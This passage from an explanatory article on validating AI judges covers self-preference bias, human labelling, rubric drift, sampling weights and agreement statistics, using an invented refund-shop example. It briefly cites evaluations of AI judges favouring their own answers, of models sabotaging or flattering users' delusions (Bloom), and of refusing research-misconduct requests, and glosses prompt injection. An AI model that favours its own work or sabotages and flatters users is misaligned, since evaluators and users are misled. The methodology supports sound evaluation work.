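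That average includes reductions of more than 100%, for judges that chose other models' wrong answers more often than their own. These offset cases where considerable self-preference remained, so 10.4% isn't a typical size for the remaining bias. Across all 54 combinations, self-preference was still statistically significant in 28, including all six on translation and truthfulness, 7 of 11 on MMLU, and only 2 of 11 on MATH-500. On MMLU, self-preference rose with model size among the Qwen2.5 judges, from 2.8 points for the smallest to 19.3 for the largest. Having judges reason step by step before the verdict didn't consistently reduce self-preference.

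The control may remove slightly too much, because if the replacement answer comes from a related model, subtracting the judge's preference for it also subtracts any preference for the judge's own model family. The judges are also older models, mostly from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, so the share that remains could differ for current models.

The control doesn't invalidate the medical result, because the two studies measure different things. Roytburg and colleagues test whether a judge favours its own wrong answer over someone else's, while Ansari and colleagues test whether it ranks an answer higher than other judges do. Uncertainty about hard questions inflates the uncorrected version of the first measure, but it would not make a judge rank its own above-average answers two places higher. Different priorities or a real preference for its own work could.

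### What a new judge, a weighting or a human standard can repair

Using a judge from a different family than the assistant's model should remove self-preference and family preference. This matters most when a team compares models from different families, because a judge related to one of them may bias the result. If the shop compares two versions of an assistant built on the same model, any self-preference raises both pass rates and largely cancels out. But a judge from another family still has its own priorities, and averaging the scores of a panel from several families doesn't make their priorities match the shop's.

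Switching to a judge from another model family also won't help much with questions that neither judge can answer. In Roytburg and colleagues' data, most of what looked like self-preference was the judge failing to recognise wrong answers, whoever had written them. A reference answer or a more capable judge is the remedy for that.

Explicit weights settle conflicts between criteria. The shop could ask about the item, the amount, the payment time and the tone in separate calls, then combine the four verdicts in code so that any factual error means rejection, regardless of tone. The code, rather than the judge, then determines how much friendliness counts. The judge can still get a single criterion wrong, and the low agreement on factual accuracy suggests that it will.

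Neither remedy identifies the right weights. To find them, the shop needs human labels from its own product, because standards vary so much between datasets. In Cao and colleagues' collection, choosing the wordier answer matched the label 79% of the time on one dataset and 27% on another. Weights learned from the first would do badly on the second. People also disagree with one another, so the shop has to decide whose labels to use before it fits the weights.

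Human labels can also reveal errors that judges share. If people reject the explanation with the 14-day deadline but judges from three model families pass it, adding a judge from a fourth family is unlikely to help.

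## Collecting human labels and revising the judge

Every figure that describes a judge depends on human labels, so a flaw in the labeling affects all of those figures. A team first decides whose verdict counts, writes a rubric and chooses outputs to label. Several people then label them without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the team settles or records their disagreements. The team revises the judge only after these steps, then tests it on labels it did not use in the revision.

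### Whose verdict counts

The invented shop could ask its refund staff or its customers whether an explanation is acceptable. Staff know the policy and would notice the 14 working days in the kettle explanation, while customers are better at spotting confusing wording. A judge that agrees with one group may not agree with the other, so the choice depends on which problems the shop most wants the judge to catch. This choice is easy to get wrong. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, note that researchers have prompted models to score essays as an "English teacher", although the guidelines for part of a widely used essay dataset say that raters should not be teachers.

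The Chrome for Developers guide recommends 30 labels from a specialist over 300 from non-specialists. One specialist is enough to start with, but the judge will inherit that person's biases. Adding a second specialist reveals disagreements, and a third can settle them by majority vote. If only one is available, the guide suggests having that person relabel a random tenth of the outputs a week later without seeing the earlier labels. If the verdicts change, the rubric isn't stable.

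### Why the rubric changes during labelling

The guide has specialists write the rubric before they label anything, but the rubric will probably change during labelling. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners grade outputs with a tool that drafts criteria and turns them into code or judge prompts. In the task provided, a model had to extract entity names from 100 tweets. The researchers found that people need criteria to grade outputs, but that grading also helps them work out what their criteria are, which they called *criteria drift*.

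Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants first failed any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entities were proper nouns. Another participant wasn't sure whether a model should be allowed to turn "#Nike" into "Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

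Nine people working mostly on one task can't show how common this is, but there's good reason to expect it elsewhere, because a rubric can't settle cases its writers didn't imagine. The shop's rubric requires explanations to include the payment time in the current policy. If an explanation gives the payment time as "by next Friday", which happens to fall within the policy's 5 working days, somebody has to decide whether it passes, and the decision may change labels already given to similar explanations. Developers of newer tools still design around this problem. For example, the tool described in *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) derives scoring criteria from the outputs instead of asking users to state them in advance.

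The shop should therefore treat its first batch as practice. One of Shankar's participants thought the tool should force everyone to look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. After such a batch, the staff can revise the rubric, settle its wording and relabel the batch. If they keep the old labels, the calibration set will mix two standards, and some of the judge's apparent mistakes will come from the change in the rubric. One participant in the study twice gave an output a bad grade only to be consistent with earlier grades, which is another reason to make relabelling easy.

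### Choosing which outputs to label

A random sample is the simplest choice because its figures apply directly to the outputs it was drawn from, but it usually contains few unacceptable outputs. In the refund example, 160 of the 200 labeled outputs are acceptable, so the sensitivity of 0.95 has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.03. The specificity of 0.65 is based on only 40 outputs, so its margin is about ±0.15. If just 5% of the assistant's outputs were unacceptable, a random sample of 200 would contain about ten of them, and the margin for specificity would be about ±0.30.

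Oversampling unacceptable outputs would help, but nobody knows which ones they are before labelling. An obvious substitute is the judge's own verdict. Suppose the shop has 2,000 outputs, of which the judge passes 1,660 and rejects 340, the same proportions as before. The staff label 100 random outputs from each group:

| | People accept | People reject | Outputs each label stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
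| Judge passes (100 labelled) | 92 | 8 | 16.6 |
| Judge rejects (100 labelled) | 24 | 76 | 3.4 |

The raw counts give a specificity of 76 / 84 = 0.90 and a sensitivity of 92 / 116 = 0.79. Both are badly wrong, because half of this sample consists of rejections, compared with 17% of all outputs. Multiplying each count by the number of outputs that a label stands for corrects this:

- specificity = (76 × 3.4) / (76 × 3.4 + 8 × 16.6) = 0.66
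- sensitivity = (92 × 16.6) / (92 × 16.6 + 24 × 3.4) = 0.95

The staff have labelled 84 unacceptable outputs instead of 40, yet the margin on specificity is still about ±0.15. Specificity depends on how many unacceptable outputs the judge passed, and the sample contains only eight of those, each representing 16.6 outputs. To narrow the margin, the shop needs another sign that the judge may have wrongly passed an output, such as a customer complaint or a rejection by a second judge.

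The judge's stated confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy. In Lail (2026), *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, GPT-5.6 Terra read descriptions of weighted three-sided dice and predicted the results of 100 rolls. Its average confidence was 90.9 out of 100 when the description contained no information about the weighting, but only 14.8 when the description was very informative and its predictions were almost exact.

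Lail also points out that a judge can be uncertain for two reasons. It may have too little data to predict how people would label an output, or people may disagree about the output. More labels can fix only the first problem. In a test on 3,113 sentence pairs with 100 human labels each, sending a tenth of the pairs for extra labels removed 83% more error when they were chosen by the estimated uncertainty from too little data than by total uncertainty. But choosing the pairs with the fewest labels so far did about as well, so a team can start with that.

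### An audit of two judges with 504 labels

Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Damage Predicts Recovery*, used disagreement between judges to decide what to label. They studied how much accuracy language models lose on financial tasks when developers compress the models to run more cheaply. On three of the tasks, models wrote free-text answers to questions about financial reports, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged whether each answer was correct, accepting equivalent forms such as 0.146 and 14.6%.

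To check this judge, the researchers had a second model, Claude Sonnet 5, judge 3,000 of the same responses. The two judges agreed on 91.6% of them and disagreed on 252. One researcher then labelled all 252 disagreements and a sample of 252 agreements, following written rules and without seeing the judges' verdicts or which model had produced each response.

Each labelled disagreement stands only for itself, while each labelled agreement stands for 2,748 / 252, or about 10.9 responses. After this weighting, the human labels matched DeepSeek's verdict 91.4% of the time and Claude's 90.0%. These figures imply that the human label matched the judges' shared verdict in about 94% of the agreements and DeepSeek's verdict in about 58% of the disagreements:

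0.916 × 0.944 + 0.084 × 0.583 = 0.914

Without the weights, DeepSeek's figure would have been only 76%, because half of the labelled cases were ones that the judges found contentious.

A team can tell which judge is closer to people from the labels on disagreements alone, since both judges get the same credit for every case on which they agree. But a team that labelled only disagreements would miss the mistakes that the judges share. By the calculation above, both judges were wrong on about 5% of all responses, which is more than half of DeepSeek's total error of 8.6%.

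DeepSeek also tended to be stricter than the human, while Claude tended to be more lenient. When Ye and colleagues rescored every compressed model with Claude, the scores rose by 4 to 15 points. A 15-point rise means that the judges disagreed on at least 15% of the answers in that case, nearly twice the average rate, so an overall agreement of 91.6% doesn't guarantee similar scores in every case.

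The paper's main conclusions didn't depend on the judge, since all the significant differences between the texts used to guide the compression stayed significant and kept their direction. The result of a release gate with a fixed threshold depends much more on the judge, because a system that scores 75% with one judge might score 85% with the other. The human labels also came from a single person who knew the study's hypothesis. Hiding the verdicts and the models' identities from that person reduces the risk of bias, but it doesn't show whether a second person would have applied the rules the same way.

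### Why labellers should not see the judge's verdict

Chrome for Developers suggests saving time by having a language model draft labels and reasons for specialists to check and correct. But the specialists may accept plausible drafts they would not have written themselves, which would make the model look more accurate than it is.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 people who labelled the themes in quotes from community conversations. Some worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1. People adopted the suggestions so often that the distribution of labels changed significantly, and the models' measured performance rose when the researchers used these labels as the standard. The suggestions didn't save time. On the main dataset, people took 54 seconds per quote without them and 66 to 91 seconds with them, although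 an extra question about the quality of the suggestions may explain the difference.

Seeing a model's suggestions influences experts too. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' average agreement with a model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% once they saw its suggestions. Both studies used tasks with a lot of room for interpretation, so the effect is probably smaller for a plain question such as whether an explanation gives the right amount. But a team needs blind labels to measure the effect on its own task, and once it has collected them, it may as well use them.

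Model drafts are still useful for finding examples or practising with the rubric. When labelling the calibration set, the shop's staff should see the request, order, policy and explanation, but not the judge's verdict, its reasons or which version of the assistant wrote the explanation.

### When labellers disagree

Even specialists using the same rubric often disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether answers to medical questions met given criteria. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases.

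Differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts and differences between criteria explained 15.8%, which left almost 82% to the individual case and to chance. A few unusually strict or lenient physicians were not the main cause of disagreement, since removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when the question lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, while real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. But missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so giving labellers the full context is worthwhile but won't prevent most disagreements.

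In Chrome's guide, specialists revise the rubric until their agreement reaches a kappa score of 0.61. If there are three or more specialists, their majority verdict then counts as the truth. This works well when discussion reveals an oversight. For example, a member of the shop's staff who overlooked the 14-day deadline will change the label once a colleague points it out. It works less well when people understand the case in the same way and still reach different verdicts.

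Suppose ten staff members decide whether a curt explanation is polite enough. Four think only a pass is reasonable, one thinks only a rejection is, and five could accept either. If the form forces a choice and those five all choose rejection, the group rejects the explanation six to four. A judge that passes it has then made a "false pass", even though nine of the ten people consider a pass reasonable.

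Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) show in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that this can lead a team to choose the wrong judge. They compared five commercial models as judges of toxic language. The judge that scored best against the usual single labels performed 34% worse than the one they chose after allowing for several reasonable answers. The 34% figure comes from the first version of the paper, which was later published as *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025).

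A simple remedy is to let labellers mark every verdict they consider reasonable, or to add the option "either". The shop's gate still has to pass or block the curt explanation, so whoever is responsible for the policy must choose a rule for such cases. But the shop should keep the individual labels and report the judge's results separately for unanimous and split cases, because a judge that fails on unanimous cases needs repair, while failures on split cases may only require a decision about the rule. In one of the two tasks that Huynh and colleagues studied, judges agreed with people significantly more often when all three annotators agreed.

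### Ways to revise a judge

Revising a judge usually starts with reading its mistakes and clarifying the criterion behind them. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested a shortcut that skips the human labels and clarifies whatever the judges disagree about. They split each rubric into small criteria, found the ones on which five judges from three companies disagreed most, and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite those using the judges' reasons and disputed cases.

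On news summaries, the judges' agreement with one another (Krippendorff's alpha) rose by 0.069 from 0.577. Their agreement with experts didn't detectably change (rank correlation moved by −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021). On medical answers and dialogue, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the study's requirements. As a control, the researchers rewrote an equal number of criteria chosen at random from those not selected. The judges' agreement with people was slightly higher with these rewrites on all three datasets, although each difference could be due to chance.

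The likely reason is that an editor can remove an ambiguity by choosing the wrong meaning. For example, judges may disagree about whether the shop's 5 working days start when the customer sends the kettle or when the shop receives it. A rewritten rubric can make them all count from the same day, but only the shop knows whether that day is the right one.

Another common revision is to add labelled examples to the prompt. In *Who judges the judges?* (May 2026), Dussert tried this with four small open models that checked answers against legal and security criteria, such as data privacy and human oversight. The table shows how often each judge matched the human label and how adding five examples per criterion changed that.

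| Judge | Without examples | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 65.8% | +11.8 |
| Phi-4-mini | 71.9% | +8.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 51.5% | +5.1 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 65.3% | −0.2 |

The examples moved Qwen's agreement in opposite directions on different topics. It rose by 43.7 points on prompt injection (instructions hidden in a text to hijack a model) and fell by 30 points on human oversight. A team that looked only at the overall figure would conclude that the examples had no effect.

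These results are tentative. The test with examples used only 44 cases, Dussert alone wrote the labels, and the paper puts the margin for a single criterion at 15 to 30 points. The paper also doesn't say where the 25 examples, five for each of the five criteria, came from. If all of them had come from the 49 labelled cases and been excluded from the test, only 24 cases would have remained. Either at least some of the examples came from elsewhere, or the judges had already seen some of the test answers, which would inflate the gains.

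Huynh and colleagues tested larger models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, on student essays. Three examples, added context and a separate request for each criterion always improved GPT-4o's agreement with people compared with the original rubric. On word choice, the rank correlation rose from 0.439 to 0.554. Llama benefited mainly from the separate requests, and adding the examples and context made it worse on three of the five criteria for one set of essays. Both studies suggest testing examples on the particular judge, one criterion at a time.

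A third kind of revision is to split a broad criterion into several narrower ones, which makes mistakes easier to locate but doesn't reliably increase agreement. When GPT-4o judged how well answers followed instructions, its rank correlation with people was 0.536 for a single overall score. When it answered a list of yes-or-no questions instead, its correlation with people's answers to the same questions was 0.464 if the questions were sent in separate requests. The correlation fell to 0.167 if they were all sent in one request, because the judge then said yes far too often. Han and Kim found that presenting the rubric as a list, without changing its wording, slightly lowered agreement among judges on the news summaries.

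If the shop does split its criterion, separate requests are also safer because the order of questions can affect a judge's answers. Dussert's judges answered four questions at a time, and reordering the questions cut Phi-4-mini's agreement on data privacy from 77.5% to 52.5%.

### Why revision uses up labels

A team can't reliably measure how well a revised judge works with the same labels it used to revise the judge. Suppose the shop reads the judge's 14 false passes, finds that ten contain a wrong payment time and adds a line about payment times to the prompt. If the judge now rejects those ten, its specificity on the same labels rises from 0.65 (26 / 40) to 0.90 (36 / 40). On new outputs, wrong payment times may be less common and other mistakes more common, so the real improvement could be much smaller. Frias's word-overlap rule for embeddings failed in this way on its second set of texts.

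Choosing the prompt that best matches the human labels inflates its score on those labels, even if nobody reads the mistakes. For example, ten prompts might each match human labels 80% of the time in the long run. On 50 labels, chance moves each score by several points, so the best of the ten will score about 89% on average if the results are independent. Real prompts make many of the same mistakes, so the inflation is usually smaller.

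The team therefore needs to set some labels aside for testing before it starts revising. It should split the labels by source, not by individual output, because near-copies in both sets would reveal test answers during revision. Han and Kim kept all summaries of the same article in one set, and they didn't extract the human labels for the final test until they had finalized the rubrics, judges and sample. The shop could likewise keep all explanations for the same order in one set. Any labelled examples in the judge's prompt must come from the revision set.

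Chrome for Developers recommends a "final exam" of 15 to 20 new labels. That is enough to expose a judge that has only learned its examples, but far too few to establish that a judge is reliable. At the shop's rate of unacceptable outputs, a set of 20 would include about four, and a judge with a specificity of 0.65 would reject all four 18% of the time (0.65⁴ = 0.18). If the judge fails the exam and the team reads its mistakes to improve the prompt, those labels join the revision set, and the next exam needs new ones.

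## Measuring agreement between judge and humans

Once the shop has labels that weren't used in the revision, it can measure how closely the judge agrees with people. In the invented set of 200 refund outputs, the judge matched the human label on 178, so raw agreement is 0.89. Some of that agreement is due to chance, because two raters who both pass most outputs will often agree even without reading them.

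### Correcting for chance

*Cohen's kappa* removes the lucky part. The judge passes 83% of the outputs and people accept 80%. If the two sets of verdicts were unrelated, both would be positive for 0.83 × 0.80 = 0.664 of the outputs and both negative for 0.17 × 0.20 = 0.034, which makes a chance agreement of 0.698. Kappa is the share of the remaining agreement that the judge achieves:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.89 − 0.698) / (1 − 0.698) = 0.64

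The table compares the refund judge with one that passes everything.

| | Refund judge | Judge that passes everything |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Chance agreement | 0.698 | 0.80 |
| Kappa | 0.64 | 0 |
| Youden's J | 0.60 | 0 |
| Unacceptable outputs passed | 35% | 100% |

Kappa identifies the useless judge as clearly as J does. In raw agreement, the useless judge is only nine points behind the real judge, which agrees with people 89% of the time but still passes 35% of unacceptable outputs.

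The 35% is uncertain, since the 95% interval for a specificity of 26 out of 40 runs from about 0.50 to 0.78. The judge may therefore pass as few as 22% of unacceptable outputs or as many as half. Kappa's interval is about as wide, roughly 0.49 to 0.78. To halve the specificity interval, the shop would need about 160 unacceptable outputs, which would mean labeling a random sample of about 800.

### Scores on a scale

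Plain kappa suits categories with no order, such as pass and reject. On an ordered scale it is too harsh, because it treats a 4 in place of a 5 as no better than a 1 in place of a 5. *Weighted kappa* charges more for larger misses. With quadratic weights, a miss of one level costs 1, a miss of two costs 4 and a miss of three costs 9:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average cost observed / average cost expected by chance)

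*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which models search for a hidden formula by experimenting on a simulator. GPT-5.4-mini then judged, on a five-level scale, how much of the formula's structure each model had recovered. On 135 answers, it gave the same level as a panel of five experts 66.7% of the time. Of its 45 misses, 43 were by a single level, and the quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.84. That kappa is a fair summary of agreement if the scores are averaged, but if a gate's threshold fell between two neighbouring levels, some of the 43 one-level misses would become wrong verdicts.

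*Krippendorff's alpha* has a similar form, 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It accepts any number of raters, tolerates missing labels and can use a different measure of distance for each kind of scale, so it suits a panel in which six members of staff each label only part of the set. However, *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that such measures were designed for human labellers. Alpha assumes that the raters are interchangeable, but a judge is not interchangeable with the people who set its standard. Chance correction also allows for random slips, such as occasionally misreading a date, whereas a model tends to repeat the same mistake, such as always accepting 14 working days.

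*Rank correlation* measures only whether two raters put outputs in the same order. Spearman's version converts each rater's scores to ranks and correlates the ranks, so it does not detect a constant offset. The earlier judge's four scores were each one point too high, yet their correlation with the human scores was perfect. Quadratic-weighted kappa for that judge is about 0.71, because the offset counts as disagreement. Rank correlation is enough to choose the better of two versions of the assistant, but a gate with a fixed threshold also depends on the level of the scores.

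Ties are another weakness of rank correlations. If 100 explanations get whole-number scores from 1 to 5, at least 20 must share a score, and statisticians disagree about how to handle so many ties.

A high rank correlation between two judges is even weaker evidence. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of harmful social behaviour by chatbots. Replacing its judge left the ranking of 26 models almost unchanged (Spearman at least 0.96). The ranking therefore depends little on which of those judges is used, but they could all be too strict or share a mistake that only people would notice.

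### Choosing a judge with 40 transcripts

Anthropic used rank correlation to choose a judge for Bloom, a tool that generates test conversations for a given behaviour, such as sabotage or flattering a user's delusions. The judge gives each transcript a score from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (*Bloom*, 2025) hand-labelled 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours and compared the labels with the scores of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest Spearman correlation with the labels, 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75.

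Forty transcripts are enough to show that Opus's scores follow the human ones closely. The approximate 95% interval for the correlation with human scores is 0.74 to 0.93 for Opus and 0.56 to 0.87 for Sonnet. These intervals overlap, but because both models scored the same transcripts, only a paired comparison could determine which is better. The sample is far too small to validate any single behaviour, since the 40 transcripts cover 12 behaviours, with three to four transcripts for each.

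The ranking of judges also has a bias that more transcripts would not remove. The researchers refined the judge's prompts by reading the mistakes of these same two models, and they say this partly explains why the two ranked highest. They finalised the prompts before the labelling, so 0.86 is a reasonable estimate for Opus with this prompt, though somewhat inflated by picking the best of 11. But it is poor evidence that Opus is a better judge than a model for which nobody had tuned the prompt.

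Bloom mainly reports the share of conversations that score 7 or more, so whether the judge and humans place transcripts on the same side of that threshold matters more than the correlation between their scores. The researchers therefore grouped the scores into low (1–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10). Opus and the human labels agreed most consistently in the low and high groups. The few cases that one rated low and the other high had causes such as heavy jargon and borderline behaviour, with no systematic error. Agreement at the extremes is reassuring for a threshold of 7, although the judge and humans can still disagree about which side a transcript belongs on when it scores 6 or 7.

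In a separate test, several judges scored each of 50 transcripts five times. The Claude models' scores almost never changed, while GPT-5's varied considerably. This test needs no human labels, but it can't detect mistakes a judge makes consistently.

### The case for J

For pass-or-reject verdicts, the choice between kappa and J depends on whether the share of acceptable outputs will change. The next table varies only that share, keeping the refund judge's sensitivity at 0.95 and specificity at 0.65.

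| Acceptable outputs | Raw agreement | Kappa | J | Passes that are right | Rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 73% | 93% |
| 80% | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 92% | 76% |
| 95% | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 98% | 41% |
| 99% | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 99.6% | 12% |

The judge is the same in every row, but as acceptable outputs become more common, raw agreement rises, while kappa rises slightly and then falls sharply. If the assistant improved from 80% to 95% acceptable outputs, a team that tracked only kappa might conclude that its judge had got worse.

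Because of such effects, Collot and colleagues argue that a statistic for choosing a judge should not depend on how common each class is, should not depend on which class is called "positive", and should count performance on both classes. Precision fails the first two conditions. The F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, also ignores correct verdicts on the negative class. Kappa and alpha depend on how common each class is, and Collot and colleagues add that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the right answers are known. J and balanced accuracy meet all three conditions and always rank judges in the same order. J is also the factor, described earlier, by which a judge shrinks true differences between versions.

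The safety judge from their earlier example has a J of 0.61, and a second judge has a J of only 0.49. On 1,000 outputs, 83 of which violate the policy, the first judge catches 63 violations and raises 133 false alarms, while the second catches 47 and raises 69. Yet the second judge has higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85) and a higher F1.

J captures only how much of a difference survives, though, and not how much random noise surrounds it. A judge that flags many outputs also has a noisier flag rate. For a small difference between two versions, the number of outputs needed to detect it is proportional to

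q × (1 − q) / J²

where q is the share of outputs that the judge flags. By this measure, the two safety judges are practically equal, because the first judge's extra false alarms cancel out its higher J. In the paper's other example, about response formats, the judge with the higher J (0.225 against 0.20) would need about a third more outputs than its rival, which raises no false alarms at all. J is therefore a good first criterion, but when two judges are close and outputs are expensive to produce, the flag rate deserves a look too.

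Balanced accuracy still performed best in a simulation in the paper that included this noise. In each of 100,000 rounds, three simulated judges ranked five models by their violation rates. Selecting the judge with the highest balanced accuracy identified the one that ranked the models best in 75.2% of rounds, compared with 70.7% for the average of the two classes' F1 scores, 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for ordinary F1. But the judges' error rates were drawn at random between 0 and 1, so about half of the judges were worse than guessing. The choice of statistic may matter less among the decent judges that a real team would consider.

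The argument also assumes that a judge makes errors at the same rates on every model it scores, but self-preference can violate this assumption. J also gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight. If a wrong payment time harms the shop more than a needless rejection does, the shop may prefer a judge with a lower J and a higher specificity, so it should report both rates next to J.

### What precision and kappa still tell a user

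Precision varies with the mix because it measures how likely an individual verdict is to be right, and that likelihood does change. Suppose staff review every explanation that the refund judge rejects. When 80% of outputs are acceptable, about three-quarters of the rejections are justified. When 95% are acceptable, most rejections are false alarms, and the staff may stop taking them seriously. J is 0.60 in both cases, so it doesn't reflect this change.

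Kappa remains useful when there is no agreed right answer, because it treats the two raters alike. It can measure agreement between two staff members, and it works with more than two categories. But interpreting a kappa also requires the raw agreement and the mix of labels.

*SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) tests whether language models refuse to help with research misconduct. Each scenario appears in four versions, ranging from openly improper ("Most Overt") to well disguised ("Most Covert"), plus a legitimate "Benign" version. GPT-5.5 judged whether each response was a refusal, and three people independently labelled 997 of the responses. The table compares the judge's labels with the humans' majority label.

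| Version of the request | All three people agree | Judge agrees with majority | Judge–human kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most Overt | 79.5% | 87.5% | 0.616 |
| Overt | 92.5% | 93.0% | 0.858 |
| Covert | 77.2% | 77.7% | 0.545 |
| Most Covert | 94.0% | 96.5% | 0.910 |
| Benign | 98.0% | 99.0% | 0.870 |

The judge agreed with people more often on Benign requests than on Most Covert ones, but its kappa was lower on Benign requests. Models answered nearly all of these, so chance agreement was very high. The agreement rate and kappa imply that only about 4% of the 200 Benign responses were refusals. The kappa of 0.870 therefore depends on roughly eight responses, and changing one or two labels would shift it noticeably.

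Agreement was lowest on Covert requests, where the judge and the majority differed on more than a fifth of the responses. The wording of the requests is a likelier explanation than disguise alone, which can't account for the high agreement on Most Covert requests. Overt and Most Covert requests are for a concrete product, such as a finished results table, and it is usually clear whether the model supplied one. Many Most Overt and Covert requests are questions about whether or how to do something, and a response can mix advice with warnings. People also disagreed with one another on Most Overt and Covert requests, which fits this explanation.

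With about 200 responses per version, the 95% interval for the judge's 77.7% on Covert requests runs from about 71% to 83%, which is narrow enough to establish that the judge does worse on them. Comparing the 16 models within a version would require more responses, since each model has only about 12.

The rows of the table are a better guide than the paper's headline kappa of 0.857 for all five versions together, which is harder to interpret. With two categories, a raw agreement of 90.8% can't produce a kappa above about 0.82. The judge's instructions use different labels for Benign responses than for the others, and the pooled figure apparently treats these as extra categories. The judge and the people both choose from the labels for the type of request they are given, so they can never confuse the two types. The extra categories therefore lower the calculated chance agreement and raise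 kappa, even though the judge is no more accurate.

### People as a yardstick

A kappa of 0.6 may be poor for checking a refund amount but excellent for judging whether an explanation is polite. Many teams therefore measure how well people agree with one another on the same outputs and check whether the judge agrees with them about as well.

Huang, Liu and colleagues did this for three judges in their scientific-law benchmark, including the one that scored recovered formulas. Five experts labelled the same cases without seeing the judges' verdicts. The last column gives the range over the ten pairs of experts.

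| What the judge decides | Judge against expert majority | Average pair of experts | Range over pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a formula written from memory matches the published one | 0.77 ± 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.62–0.88 |
| Whether a formula meets scientific requirements | 0.82 ± 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.82–0.91 |
| How much of the hidden structure a formula recovers | 0.84 ± 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.74–0.90 |

All three judges fall within the human range, and the researchers conclude that the judges are reliable enough to score the benchmark. The comparison somewhat favors the judges, because they are compared with the majority of five experts, while the human figures compare single experts with each other. The majority is less noisy than any one expert, so it is easier to agree with. A fairer test would compare the judge and each expert with the majority of the other four experts. Even with this advantage,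 the judge only reaches the bottom of the human range on scientific requirements.

The sample for each judge was 135 answers, 15 from each of nine models. With a margin of 0.11, the first judge's agreement with humans could be nearly as low as that of the pair of experts who agreed least, or as high as that of the pair who agreed most. This sample is large enough to rule out a judge being much worse than people, but too small to establish that the two are equal. Fifteen answers per model are also too few to detect moderate favouritism towards one model. The second judge has a narrower margin because each answer came with several requirements to check, 892 in total.

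The level of human agreement used for comparison also depends on how the raters worked. SummEval is a collection of 1,600 machine-written summaries that three experts rated in two rounds. In the second round, they could see one another's earlier scores, and alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71. A judge that matched the experts' first-round agreement would look clearly worse than the experts in the second round, even if its scores stayed the same.

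High agreement among people doesn't prove that they are measuring the right thing, either. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge with the experts and with five crowdworkers who rated the same summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings, depending on the quality rated, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers were consistent with one another, as one worker's ratings correlated at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the others. But their ratings depended on which article a summary came from and hardly at all on which system had written it, so they were of little use for comparing systems. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did. Reports of a judge's agreement with humans therefore need to specify who the human raters were.

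### How noisy labels make a judge look human

When people disagree a lot, a mediocre judge can match the level of agreement between them. If two members of staff disagree about whether an explanation should pass, any verdict, even a coin toss, agrees with one of them. Elangovan and colleagues found in a simulation that when enough items were disputed, a random labeller could appear to agree with people better than they agreed with each other.

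The same thing happens with real data. In MNLI, five people each labelled whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Elangovan and colleagues compared these labels with those of Claude 3 Sonnet. Over all items in one part of the dataset, alpha was 0.70 among people and 0.72 between the model's label and the human majority, so the model looked slightly better than a person. The picture changed when they separated the items by how far people had agreed:

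| Items | Alpha among people | Alpha between model and majority |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree (58%) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree (25%) | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agree (16%) | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The model beat the human figure only where people disagreed. When all five people gave the same answer, the model gave a different one 11% of the time, and 20% of the time on SNLI, a similar dataset.

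The gap between 1.00 and 0.83 overstates the model's disadvantage. Choosing only unanimous items guarantees a human alpha of 1.00, but a sixth person would probably have disagreed on some of them. The 11% is still informative because unanimous items are the clearest cases, and a judge should rarely get them wrong. It gives the shop another reason to report unanimous and disputed explanations separately.

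### Testing whether a judge can replace a person

Comparing two agreement figures by eye doesn't settle how close they need to be. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a statistical test for this, which needs at least three human annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well that annotator and the judge each match the remaining annotators.

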